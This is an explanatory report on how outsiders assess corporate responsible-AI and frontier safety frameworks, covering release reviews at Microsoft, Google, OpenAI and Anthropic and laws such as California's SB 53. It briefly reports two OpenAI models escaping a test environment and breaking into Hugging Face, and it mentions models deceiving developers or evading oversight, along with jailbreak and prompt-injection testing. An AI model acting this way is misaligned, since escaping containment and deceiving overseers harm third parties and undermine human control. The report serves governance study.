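# Assessing corporate responsible-AI frameworks from outside the company

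## What a responsible-AI framework is and what outside reviewers ask of it

A responsible-AI framework is the set of principles, internal rules, reviews and roles that a company says it uses to govern its AI. Most large AI developers publish parts of theirs. The published part usually opens with principles, which are broad values such as fairness, transparency or safety that do not by themselves require any specific action. It then describes how the company applies them before it releases a model or product. Researchers, investors, regulators and others outside the company try to determine whether these statements affect what it releases. They seldom see the internal records that would settle the question, so they rely on published documents, tests of finished products, leaks and, in a few recent cases, negotiated access.

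### From a principle to a release decision

Suppose a company has finished building a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. Customers are waiting for it, and the company has a published principle that its AI treats people fairly. The company must now decide whether to release the tool, with or without conditions, or to delay or refuse the release. As it stands, the principle gives the company no basis for stopping the launch, because nobody can tell whether the tool meets it.

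Suppose 50% of the men and 30% of the women who apply for a job are qualified, and a hiring tool rejects 10% of qualified applicants and recommends 10% of unqualified ones in both groups. It will recommend 50% of the men (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) and 34% of the women (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). The tool is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but probably not if it means similar rates of recommendation. The women's rate is 68% of the men's, below the four-fifths ratio that US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough warning sign of discrimination in hiring. Both definitions have serious defenders, and the company has to pick one. That choice turns the principle of fairness into a requirement, a specific internal rule that a product team can meet or fail.

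The requirement still needs four of the six links: a test, a threshold, a person with authority to decide, and a consequence. A threshold is a stated level of capability, risk or error at which the framework requires a particular response.

| Link | In the hiring tool | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "Our AI treats people fairly" | No principle covers the harm in question |
| Requirement | The tool must wrongly reject qualified women and qualified men at similar rates | The rule tells teams to "consider fairness", which any team can do |
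| Test | The team runs the tool on 20,000 past applications that recruiters have rated independently | The applications come from one country and the company sells the tool in thirty |
| Threshold | A gap of at most 2 percentage points | The team reports a gap of 6 points and no rule classes that as too large |
| Person who decides | A named officer outside the product team must sign | The officer only advises, and the head of product signs |
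| Consequence | Without a signature the launch waits for a fix and a new test | The company launches anyway, or grants a waiver every time |

If any one of the six links breaks, the principle has no effect on the release. For example, a strict threshold cannot stop a release if the officer who applies it can only give advice. The principle may still do some good earlier on, since an engineer who takes it seriously may build a better tool.

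Companies usually connect their principles to release decisions through a release review, an internal check that a product must pass before a release decision. Outsiders tend to see the principles and the release decisions, but little of how one leads to the other. Microsoft, for example, names fairness among its principles and describes a central pre-release check, but its public summary gives no numerical threshold for failing a product as unfair.

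### What a reviewer can ask

In nearly every outside assessment, reviewers ask whether the written rules bind the company to anything, whether the company followed them, and whether the released product behaves in line with the company's principles. The answers can differ for the same product, and each question requires a different kind of evidence.

Reviewers can tell whether a framework's rules are binding by reading them closely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, found that most of the twelve companies it examined attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final say. A company can hardly break a rule like that, so reviewers learn little from finding that it complied.

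Compliance with a firm rule is harder to see from outside. The reviewer of the hiring tool would want the date of the test, the measured gap and the name of the person who signed off. The nearest public substitute is the model card or system card, a document published with a model or product that reports its intended use, tests, limits and safeguards. The company writes the card itself and rarely publishes one for a product that its review stopped.

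Outside reviewers can test the product's behaviour directly, at least once it is on sale. Testing by people independent of the developer is called third-party evaluation, to distinguish it from the developer's own testing, or first-party evaluation. But good results are only weak evidence that the company's rules work. The hiring tool might treat women and men alike because the review worked, or because the training data happened to be balanced. It might also discriminate even though everyone followed the procedure exactly, if the company set the threshold too loosely.

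The hardest of these questions is whether the rules changed a decision, because a reviewer has to know what the company would have done without them. In August 2026, OpenAI said that an upcoming model called Astra had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattack capability and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The pause is consistent with the threshold working as intended, but public evidence doesn't show whether the threshold caused it. A month earlier, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a company in that position might well have paused without a written threshold.

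### From company principles to frontier safety frameworks

The first wave of company documents appeared around 2018. Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon drone-imagery project. Microsoft set out six principles the same year: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Many other companies, governments and professional bodies issued similar lists, which contained little about procedure. Some companies later wrote internal standards under their principles, and these standards were the first to set requirements in the strict sense.

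A second family, frontier safety frameworks, consists of published policies on severe risks from the most capable models, usually tying dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks and to state at what point a model's risks would become intolerable. Twelve had done so by the time of the SaferAI study. The names vary ("preparedness framework", "responsible scaling policy", "frontier AI framework"), but the intended logic is much the same. Stelling and colleagues describe it as an if-then pair: if a measurable sign of risk reaches a set level, safeguards must reach a matching level, and if the company cannot achieve this, it should stop developing or deploying the model.

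The two families differ most in scope. Principles apply to every product a company makes and to everyday harms such as bias, loss of privacy or poor accessibility. Frontier safety frameworks apply to a few models and a short list of dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, so they would never cover the hiring tool. The two also differ in form, because only frontier safety frameworks are meant to contain thresholds.

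Responsible-AI frameworks and frontier safety frameworks both cover safety, and a new general-purpose model may have to satisfy both before launch. If a hiring tool runs on such a model, the model could pass every weapons test in the frontier safety framework and still rank women below equally qualified men. Reviewers who grade only the frontier framework, as much recent outside work does, learn nothing about the company's record on fairness.

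Companies also revise both kinds of text. A material change is an edit that alters what a commitment requires, of whom, when, or with what consequence. A silent revision is a material change that the company does not identify in its own account of the revision. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its commitments has to know which version was in force on the day of the release.

### Who the outside reviewers are

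Academics mostly want findings that others can repeat and compare across companies. They and research nonprofits build scorecards from indicators. Each indicator is a question, such as whether the company names an officer who can block a release, which the scorer answers from evidence and turns into a score. Campaigning nonprofits look for specific promises and for evidence of a breach strong enough to publish. Journalists need to know what happened in a particular case, and they depend on insiders and internal documents to confirm it.

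Investors use the framework to judge their exposure to fines, lawsuits and delayed launches. Business customers need facts about the version they are buying more than they need a grade for the company. A bank that builds the hiring tool into its own recruitment, for example, may inherit operational or legal risks from the developer. Regulators ask whether the company's documents and conduct comply with the law, and they are the only reviewers on this list who can compel answers. Embedded evaluators, a newer kind of reviewer, are outside assessors who have staff-like access inside a company under an agreement. They can see the middle of the chain, but the company has helped write the terms of their access.

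### What the law requires as of December 2026

Until recently, a company that dropped or ignored its framework risked legal consequences only under the general law on deceptive statements. Three legal instruments have changed that for severe risks, and the European one covers a somewhat wider range of risks.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from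 a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, safeguards, use of third-party assessors and how it reviews these when deciding whether to deploy a model.

The statute sets no threshold of its own. Of the six links, the company supplies the requirement, the test, the threshold and the person who decides, and the state adds a consequence. Only the Attorney General can seek this civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which also applies when a company fails to comply with its own framework. For the smallest company in scope, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The arrangement also rewards vagueness, since a loosely worded framework is harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear, and critics have already alleged a first breach.

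Several other duties in SB 53 produce evidence that outsiders can use:

- When it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, or before, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card can serve for this.
- Within 30 days of a material modification to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification.
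- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. These filings are exempt from public-records requests. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual report with anonymized totals.

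The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 did not trigger California's AI safety law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The break-in fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident. Three of the four reportable kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

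Policy researchers and officials now disagree over who should set the standards. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's design as a way of gathering evidence. They reason that companies know most about the technology, so companies should design the safeguards and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check the claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a November announcement from the Governor of California, goes further and recommends that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and hold the power to order an emergency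 shutdown. These recommendations are not yet law. California has enacted two bills on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, but the auditor registry that AB 1405 creates is not due until January 1, 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

As of December 2026, New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force; it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely, with the same size limits and the same duty for companies to comply with their own frameworks. Where it differs, it is mostly stricter. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which may make it easier for the state to act against an empty framework. It must report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has occurred. Repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million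 each. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state, though the statement covers ownership and contacts, not safety practice. Registration opened in November, and the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists as starting in 2027.

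The AI Act is binding in the European Union, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. Unlike in California, the criteria come from outside the company and the document goes to a regulator, so the public may see less of it. A company that does not sign must still satisfy the Act by other means. The Act's duties include documenting each model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks from cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The last of these is closer to the concerns of the older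 principles. The hiring tool, however, would fall under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order corrections and impose fines, as Gao (高, 2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is well above the American penalties. The Commission has also opened a complaints tool for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

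## What companies say about how products are approved for release

Outside reviewers usually start with a company's own account of its release process. A journalist cannot show that a company skipped a review without knowing which reviews the company requires, and a regulator with a few dozen staff will begin with the steps the company says it takes. Microsoft and Google publish yearly reports that cover ordinary products as well as models. OpenAI and Anthropic write mostly about models and what must happen when one becomes dangerous.

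### From questionnaire to release at Microsoft

Microsoft has kept its six principles since 2018 but has changed the rules under them several times. It wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for product teams, in 2019. It revised the Standard in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and has now rewritten the whole document, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part.

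Microsoft's new Standard has one chapter for AI that the company develops and another for AI applications from other companies that it deploys. The developer chapter sorts products into models, platform services (tools with which customers build their own AI) and applications. Core requirements apply to all three, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents that act on a user's behalf, or chatbots that hold long personal conversations. For those chatbots, for example, teams must use techniques that prevent human-like behavior and must help users avoid emotional entanglement. The firmest release rule in the report is in the deployer chapter, which prohibits any deployment in a "restricted" category. The report does not list these categories.

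A product team first answers a few factual questions about what it is building, and software then assigns requirements based on the answers. A team that misdescribes its product may therefore get lighter requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality control to this process, but does not report how often the checks catch a wrong answer.

Some products also need a Sensitive Use review, in which the company's Office of Responsible AI works with the product team. Any one of three triggers is enough, and foreseeable misuse counts as well as intended use:

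- The product could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that prioritizes access to healthcare could.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury. Microsoft's example is a safety alert system in a factory.
- It could restrict or undermine human rights, for instance through cameras in public places that discourage people from assembling.

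The hiring tool would almost certainly meet the first of these.

Testing comes next, and the product team does much of it. Central teams add automated benchmarks, and for novel or high-impact products Microsoft can call on its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025. From July 2025 to June 2026, the company handled nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews and more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews. Even if every operation had covered a different product, the Red Team would have reached about one in 25 of the generative AI cases. For the rest, reviewers presumably relied on automated tests and on evidence from the team that wanted to launch the product.

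Nearly 2,500 reviews a year is about ten every working day. It is unclear what each review involves, because Microsoft describes the same figure as pre-release reviews, as releases it assessed, and as cases that teams submitted for expert guidance. A request for guidance may not end in approval or rejection. The Sensitive Use figure is easier to interpret. It accounts for almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 submissions since 2019, so the programme is much busier than it used to be. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers.

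### One product against the six links

Copilot Cowork is an agent inside Microsoft 365 that sends emails, schedules meetings and carries out other office tasks. It went through a Sensitive Use review, and Microsoft chose it as a case study. The main risks the reviewers identified were harmful content, unreliable work, jailbreaks (requests worded to get around the safeguards) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in a document or web page that the agent will read).

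| Link | What Microsoft reports | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | None by name, though safety and security are clearly at stake | Which principles the reviewers applied |
| Requirement | Users must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless their first instruction already allowed it | Whether the Standard demands this or the team chose it |
| Test | The product team ran custom evaluations of harmful output, both kinds of attack, and keeping to the task | The number of trials and the failure rates |
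| Threshold | The results showed "a higher degree of resistance" | What the resistance was higher than, and what level would have been too low |
| Person who decides | The Sensitive Uses team and the Red Team helped to identify the risks | Who approved the release, and whether that person could have refused |
| Consequence | Limited release in late March 2026, general release in June | Whether any test result could have stopped the launch or led to the staged release |

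The case study outlines the test and names a specific safeguard, so readers learn what the team worried about and what it built. It does not state the threshold the product had to meet or who decided whether to release it. These details matter most here, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether the approval was more than a formality.

The reason for the review is also unclear. Microsoft says Cowork qualified because of its agentic capabilities, which are not among the three published triggers. An agent with access to someone's mailbox could do serious harm, so the reviewers may have decided that Cowork met one of the three. Or the programme, which also covers emerging technologies, may review agents routinely. An outsider would need to know which explanation is right to predict which products get the stricter review.

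### Test results that changed a product

The clearest example in Microsoft's report of a test leading to a change is MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in fall 2025. The team first tested the model without filters and found that it could produce a limited range of harmful images. It then switched on filters for prompts and images, added more detectors after tests with hostile prompts, and ran a public benchmark. A final review, which covered only child safety, found that the model might draw children when the user had not explicitly asked for them, for instance in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive, which blocked more images, including some harmless ones. Microsoft judged this acceptable because the potential harm was so serious.

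Microsoft's account is better evidence than a statement that safety guides design, because it connects a specific finding to a specific change that made the product slightly worse for ordinary users. It would be stronger if Microsoft said how often the unrequested children appeared, how far it moved the filter and how many harmless images the filter now blocks. The adjustment also does not show that a reviewer would have refused the release without it. The "sensitivity threshold" is a setting inside the product, which a team can change even if the company has no threshold for release.

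For the successor, MAI-Image-2, reviewers checked more than 2,000 generated images by hand. They found a very small number of possible problems, all ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft rated the risk as low. But by a standard statistical rule, finding no clear failures in 2,000 images means the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,000 (0.15%) at 95% confidence, or 1,500 images per million. That estimate assumes the test images resembled what real users request. Microsoft gives no threshold for deciding whether such a rate is low enough.

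In another case, testing seems to have set the limits of the release. Copilot Health answers medical questions using a person's records and data from wearable devices. The Sensitive Use review identified a risk that it would answer without enough context, for example if someone with calf pain didn't mention a recent long-haul flight. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft released it only to selected US users aged 18 and over, to match the people studied before launch. This avoids the mismatch between test and market in the hiring example.

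Every product in Microsoft's case studies reached users. A company choosing a handful of examples from thousands of reviews will naturally choose ones that went well, so the cases show that reviews can improve a product but give little evidence of how often they do.

### How far outsiders can follow the fairness principle

Microsoft published the 2022 version of its Standard in full, and it set three fairness goals. AI systems should work about equally well for different demographic groups. Systems that allocate resources or opportunities, such as jobs, loans or housing, should minimize disparities between groups. Systems that describe or depict people should avoid stereotyping, demeaning or omitting them. Teams had to identify the groups most at risk and evaluate the system for each. The Standard set no company-wide limit on the gap between groups.

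The 2026 report covers each goal, though unevenly. It comes closest to giving a measurement for depictions of people. Microsoft lists "fair representation of people" among the subjects of the benchmarks it has added to an internal testing platform, but gives no metric, passing score or result.

In discussing equal quality of service, the company describes work on languages that AI handles badly, including a public ranking of speech recognition systems that starts with 39 African languages. This work addresses a real inequality, but it does not show whether a given product works as well for, for example, older English speakers as for younger ones.

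There is the least evidence about products that affect jobs, loans and similar opportunities, where unfairness can harm people most. The first Sensitive Use trigger should cover these products. Microsoft's percentages imply that about 28 of the roughly 450 recent cases were custom systems for healthcare and life sciences, and about 13 were for financial services. Microsoft reports no comparison between groups for any of them. Copilot Cowork avoids part of the problem because it declines to evaluate individual employees or to profile people by protected characteristics such as race. That may be a sensible rule for an office assistant, but a hiring tool can't decline to evaluate people.

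So the hiring tool would go through the questionnaire, meet the first trigger and enter a Sensitive Use review. Public documents do not show which groups the team would then have to compare, which kind of error would count or how large a gap would stop the launch. The rewritten Standard may well specify all of this, but the report describes how the Standard is organized without printing its requirements. Outsiders can therefore learn less about Microsoft's current fairness rules than they could about the 2022 ones.

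### Google's launch reviews

Google divides its reviews between models and the applications it builds on them. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, approves model releases. Applications go through the company's general launch software, central risk reviews by experts, and several forums of their own. In each case, reviewers ask whether the safeguards reduce the risks enough.

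Google names the forum, whereas Microsoft does not name an equivalent body in the Cowork case. But Google's description leaves out who sits on the forum, how members vote and what happens when they disagree. A separate AGI Futures Council, which brings together senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence.

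Google cites its Gemini 3 model as an example of the process. The company tested the model against the "Critical Capability Levels" in its frontier safety framework, thresholds to which it had recently added one for harmful manipulation of users. It also gave outside testers early access. It then published a separate report on how it had evaluated the model against the thresholds and why it considered the release safe. Outsiders can examine the argument in that report, which they could not do if Google had only stated that the forum approved the release.

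For applications, the most useful details are rules that anyone can check in the finished product. Google's browsing agent for Chrome must get a person's confirmation before it makes a payment, posts on social media or uses login credentials. A tester can ask it to buy something and see whether it asks for confirmation first. Counts of internal tests are harder to use. One of Google's red teams completed over 350 exercises in 2025, compared with Microsoft's roughly 100 operations, but an exercise and an operation may involve very different amounts of work.

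### Release by threshold at OpenAI and Anthropic

Frontier safety frameworks are based on what a model can do, whereas Microsoft's Sensitive Use triggers are based on what a product will be used for. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what the companies' policies share. The elements include if-then commitments on safeguards, a timetable for evaluations before and after deployment, and oversight from inside and outside the company.

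The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches High capability in a dangerous area, the company will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

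OpenAI paused some internal work in August 2026, when its evidence on Astra was still preliminary, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. That document also described stronger security for research environments and wider monitoring of models' written reasoning. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had classed Astra as the first model to reach the upper threshold, Critical, because it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released Astra with additional safeguards.

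In the Astra case, OpenAI applied its own threshold and accepted a substantial sacrifice. The case also shows how much discretion the framework leaves the company. The definition of Critical is fairly clear about when OpenAI must act, but release depends on the phrase "sufficiently minimize," which is much less clear about when the company has done enough.

In the autumn OpenAI added more structure around its decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, with a review before the model moves from one to the next:

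1. During research, the company contains the model in isolated test environments.
2. Before staff can use it for their own work, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and it then monitors the model closely.
3. Before outside release, the company adds protection against misuse and misaligned behavior on a large scale.

The middle review matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can buy it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A reviewer who looks only at the date of public release would miss two earlier decisions.

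OpenAI also wants to support these decisions with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Safety cases are useful because the developer has to argue that the system is safe and expose each step to criticism, whereas an ordinary test report may show only that nobody found a problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can fully anticipate. Those guidelines concern training, and a safety case for a finished product would also have to cover customers, misuse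 and the safeguards around the model.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the California and EU rules, which made it harder to tell which document binds the company. The new framework covers models OpenAI has deployed externally and, for risks from models that evade oversight, some internal uses. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Since California's SB 53 obliges a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, OpenAI might argue that a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework is voluntary.

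Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the April 2025 text may not describe current practice. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, it is unclear who now does the assessments on which the framework's thresholds depend.

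Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works similarly. Under the 2025 version, the company tested each significantly more capable model against capability thresholds. A model needed stricter safeguards if it had crossed a threshold or if Anthropic could not rule that out. Staff wrote one report on the model's capabilities and another on whether the safeguards met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors.

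Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but it could no longer rule that out, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards. Requiring these safeguards unless the risk can be ruled out makes it less likely that inconclusive tests will lead to a release with too little protection. The company has since revised the policy, so the 2025 procedure may not reflect how it handles releases today.

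### Refusals, overrides and thresholds

These accounts describe procedures at length but give almost no information about outcomes. Microsoft does not report how many of its nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews or 450 Sensitive Use reviews ended in a refusal, a delay or a change to the product. It gives much more detail about problems that people report after release. In 2025 its security response center received over 11,000 AI-related submissions and escalated more than 600 into full cases. Of those cases, 21.3% involved disclosure of information, 13.0% involved harm from AI output, and 28.0% turned out not to be vulnerabilities.

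Google's description of its launch forums also doesn't include the number of decisions they made. A total would be less informative for OpenAI and Anthropic because they release few major models, and the public can follow some of their decisions individually. But outsiders usually learn of a delay only if the company announces it.

OpenAI is the most explicit about who can override a review. Its leadership can reject the safety group's recommendations, including those for stronger safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer shared the final decision. At both companies, then, someone responsible for the business takes part in the final decision. Microsoft has a Responsible AI Council under its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, with quarterly oversight meetings. Microsoft's report does not say whether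 a product team can appeal to the Council or whether a senior executive can waive a requirement. Under its rules for third-party applications, teams must document the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead, so the company probably has internal records of some close decisions.

Published thresholds exist mainly for severe risks, and they describe capabilities in words. For ordinary products, companies mention limits without saying what they are. Microsoft's marketing staff, for instance, halt deployment of a customer-service agent if it misses its "quality bars" for safety and for sticking to its sources. These bars are thresholds with a consequence, as the six-link chain requires, but Microsoft does not publish them, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are strict or whether the agent has ever missed one.

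### Why companies hold back the details

Microsoft doesn't explain why it leaves out the results of its reviews. Companies usually justify keeping release information private by citing trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, the same grounds on which SB 53 lets them redact their published documents. Some of these reasons are persuasive for particular details. Publishing the exact setting of Microsoft's child-safety filter would make the filter easier to get around, and publishing a full account of how Astra breaks into protected systems would be worse. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded evaluators, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also provide for disclosure periods around publication.

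There is also a scientific argument for caution about numbers. Microsoft says its own researchers have found serious weaknesses in common red-teaming metrics and in using one AI system to grade another. A company could reasonably worry that a precise threshold based on a poor measure would give false confidence, or would encourage teams to pass the test without making the product safer. That worry is a good reason to publish the method along with the number, but a weaker reason to publish neither, because the company still has to decide on some basis that a product is safe enough.

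None of these arguments is a strong reason to withhold totals. A company could report how many products its reviewers approved unchanged, required changes to, delayed or refused without revealing any attack method and while revealing hardly any commercial secrets. Companies could fairly object that readers would misinterpret the totals, since a low refusal rate could mean either that the reviews work well or that they approve everything. Microsoft, for example, tries to bring its experts in early, and a team that hears in the first month that its idea will not pass may drop it without ever receiving a formal refusal. The number of products that reviewers changed or delayed, and the number of waivers, would help readers tell which explanation is right. Microsoft already publishes a comparable breakdown of its security cases, with a warning that the data are noisy and show only general trends,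 and it could attach the same warning to totals for its release reviews.

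## Theories of why companies keep or break their stated principles

Microsoft publishes no count of refused or delayed products. Outsiders can explain this in several ways, and which explanation seems likely depends partly on how they think companies behave. The main theories of company behavior come from an ethicist, from sociologists who studied schools, hospitals and the space shuttle, and from people who helped design the frontier safety frameworks.

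### Why agreement on principles settles little

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many of these resembled the four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy and act justly. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that the resemblance is misleading because medicine has four supports for its principles that AI development lacks.

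Doctors share a broad aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first, whereas AI companies owe their fiduciary duty to shareholders. Medicine also has long-standing professional norms, which it revised after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and proven ways of applying principles to particular cases, including ethics committees and precedents. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a board can take away the doctor's license. Most countries don't require software engineers to have a license. Hospitals also have to balance budgets, but Mittelstadt argues that they do so under strict regulation that protects patients.

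Mittelstadt calls a concept like fairness "essentially contested". The hiring tool could satisfy one definition of fairness and fail another. Each step from principle to requirement also needs its own justification. Agreeing that the hiring tool should be fair does not justify a limit of 2 percentage points over a limit of 5.

Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of professional codes of conduct, which found that having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless the organization built it into its culture and enforced it. So the argument doesn't rule out that principles can work. It now applies more strongly to the older principles than to frontier safety frameworks, because California and the EU have supplied some of the missing enforcement, mainly for severe risks.

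### Ethics washing

Some critics think companies publish principles mainly to improve their reputations. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, use the term "ethics washing" for cases in which ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", while product plans and release schedules determine the real decisions. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that talk of AI "ethics" instead of AI "politics" makes companies' influence seem normal and narrows the space for real debate. Mittelstadt reports a related suspicion, that industry initiatives are meant to delay regulation, and finds it hard to dismiss. A company gives up nothing by signing a code with no enforceable duties, and doing so can improve its reputation at once.

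Wilfley and her colleagues examined OpenAI's public language from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of 424 web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, "ethics" terms appeared on the site seven times, and "safe" or "safety" appeared 687 times. The article with the most mentions of "ethics" announced a new compliance chief and used the word only in the title of his previous job at Uber. The rate was higher in OpenAI's research publications, at 31 of 180 (17.2%).

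Word counts cannot prove ethics washing. OpenAI can discuss bias without using the word "ethics", and its firmest commitments are about safety. Another company could use the word often and still ignore ethics in practice. The counts are better evidence of which concerns OpenAI puts first in public.

One version of the charge, that companies publish principles to avoid regulation, is easier to check. A company with that motive should oppose laws that would bind it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which is evidence against the simplest form of this claim, although a company may also welcome rules it expects to meet anyway.

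### Decoupling

A company can display rules that barely affect its work even when no one intends to deceive. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations build elaborate formal structures, which often have little to do with their daily activity, because society comes to expect certain departments, job titles and procedures. An organization that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they work. A company that opened a responsible-AI office because investors and regulators expected one would fit this description.

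General rules suit particular cases badly, and following them takes time and money. The organization could reject the rules, admit that it ignores them or promise to reform, but all of these would damage its standing. Instead, it usually does what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, keeping the formal structure on display while letting the work follow practical needs. Managers leave decisions to professionals, goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and data on results disappear. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients," they write, meaning that hospitals count treatments and try to ignore cure rates.

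Microsoft reports a count of reviews without their outcomes. This is weak evidence of decoupling, because a company might also withhold outcomes to protect confidentiality or to avoid publishing misleading statistics.

Meyer and Rowan insist that the good faith inside such organizations is "in no way fraudulent". Staff who believe in the formal structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Outsiders also help maintain the arrangement, because accrediting agencies and government bodies often accept credentials and vague goals at face value. The theory also implies that gaps between principles and practice should be widest where results are hard to judge. For example, a customer can quickly see whether a browsing agent asks before paying, but cannot easily see whether a hiring tool treats women fairly.

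### Structural secrecy

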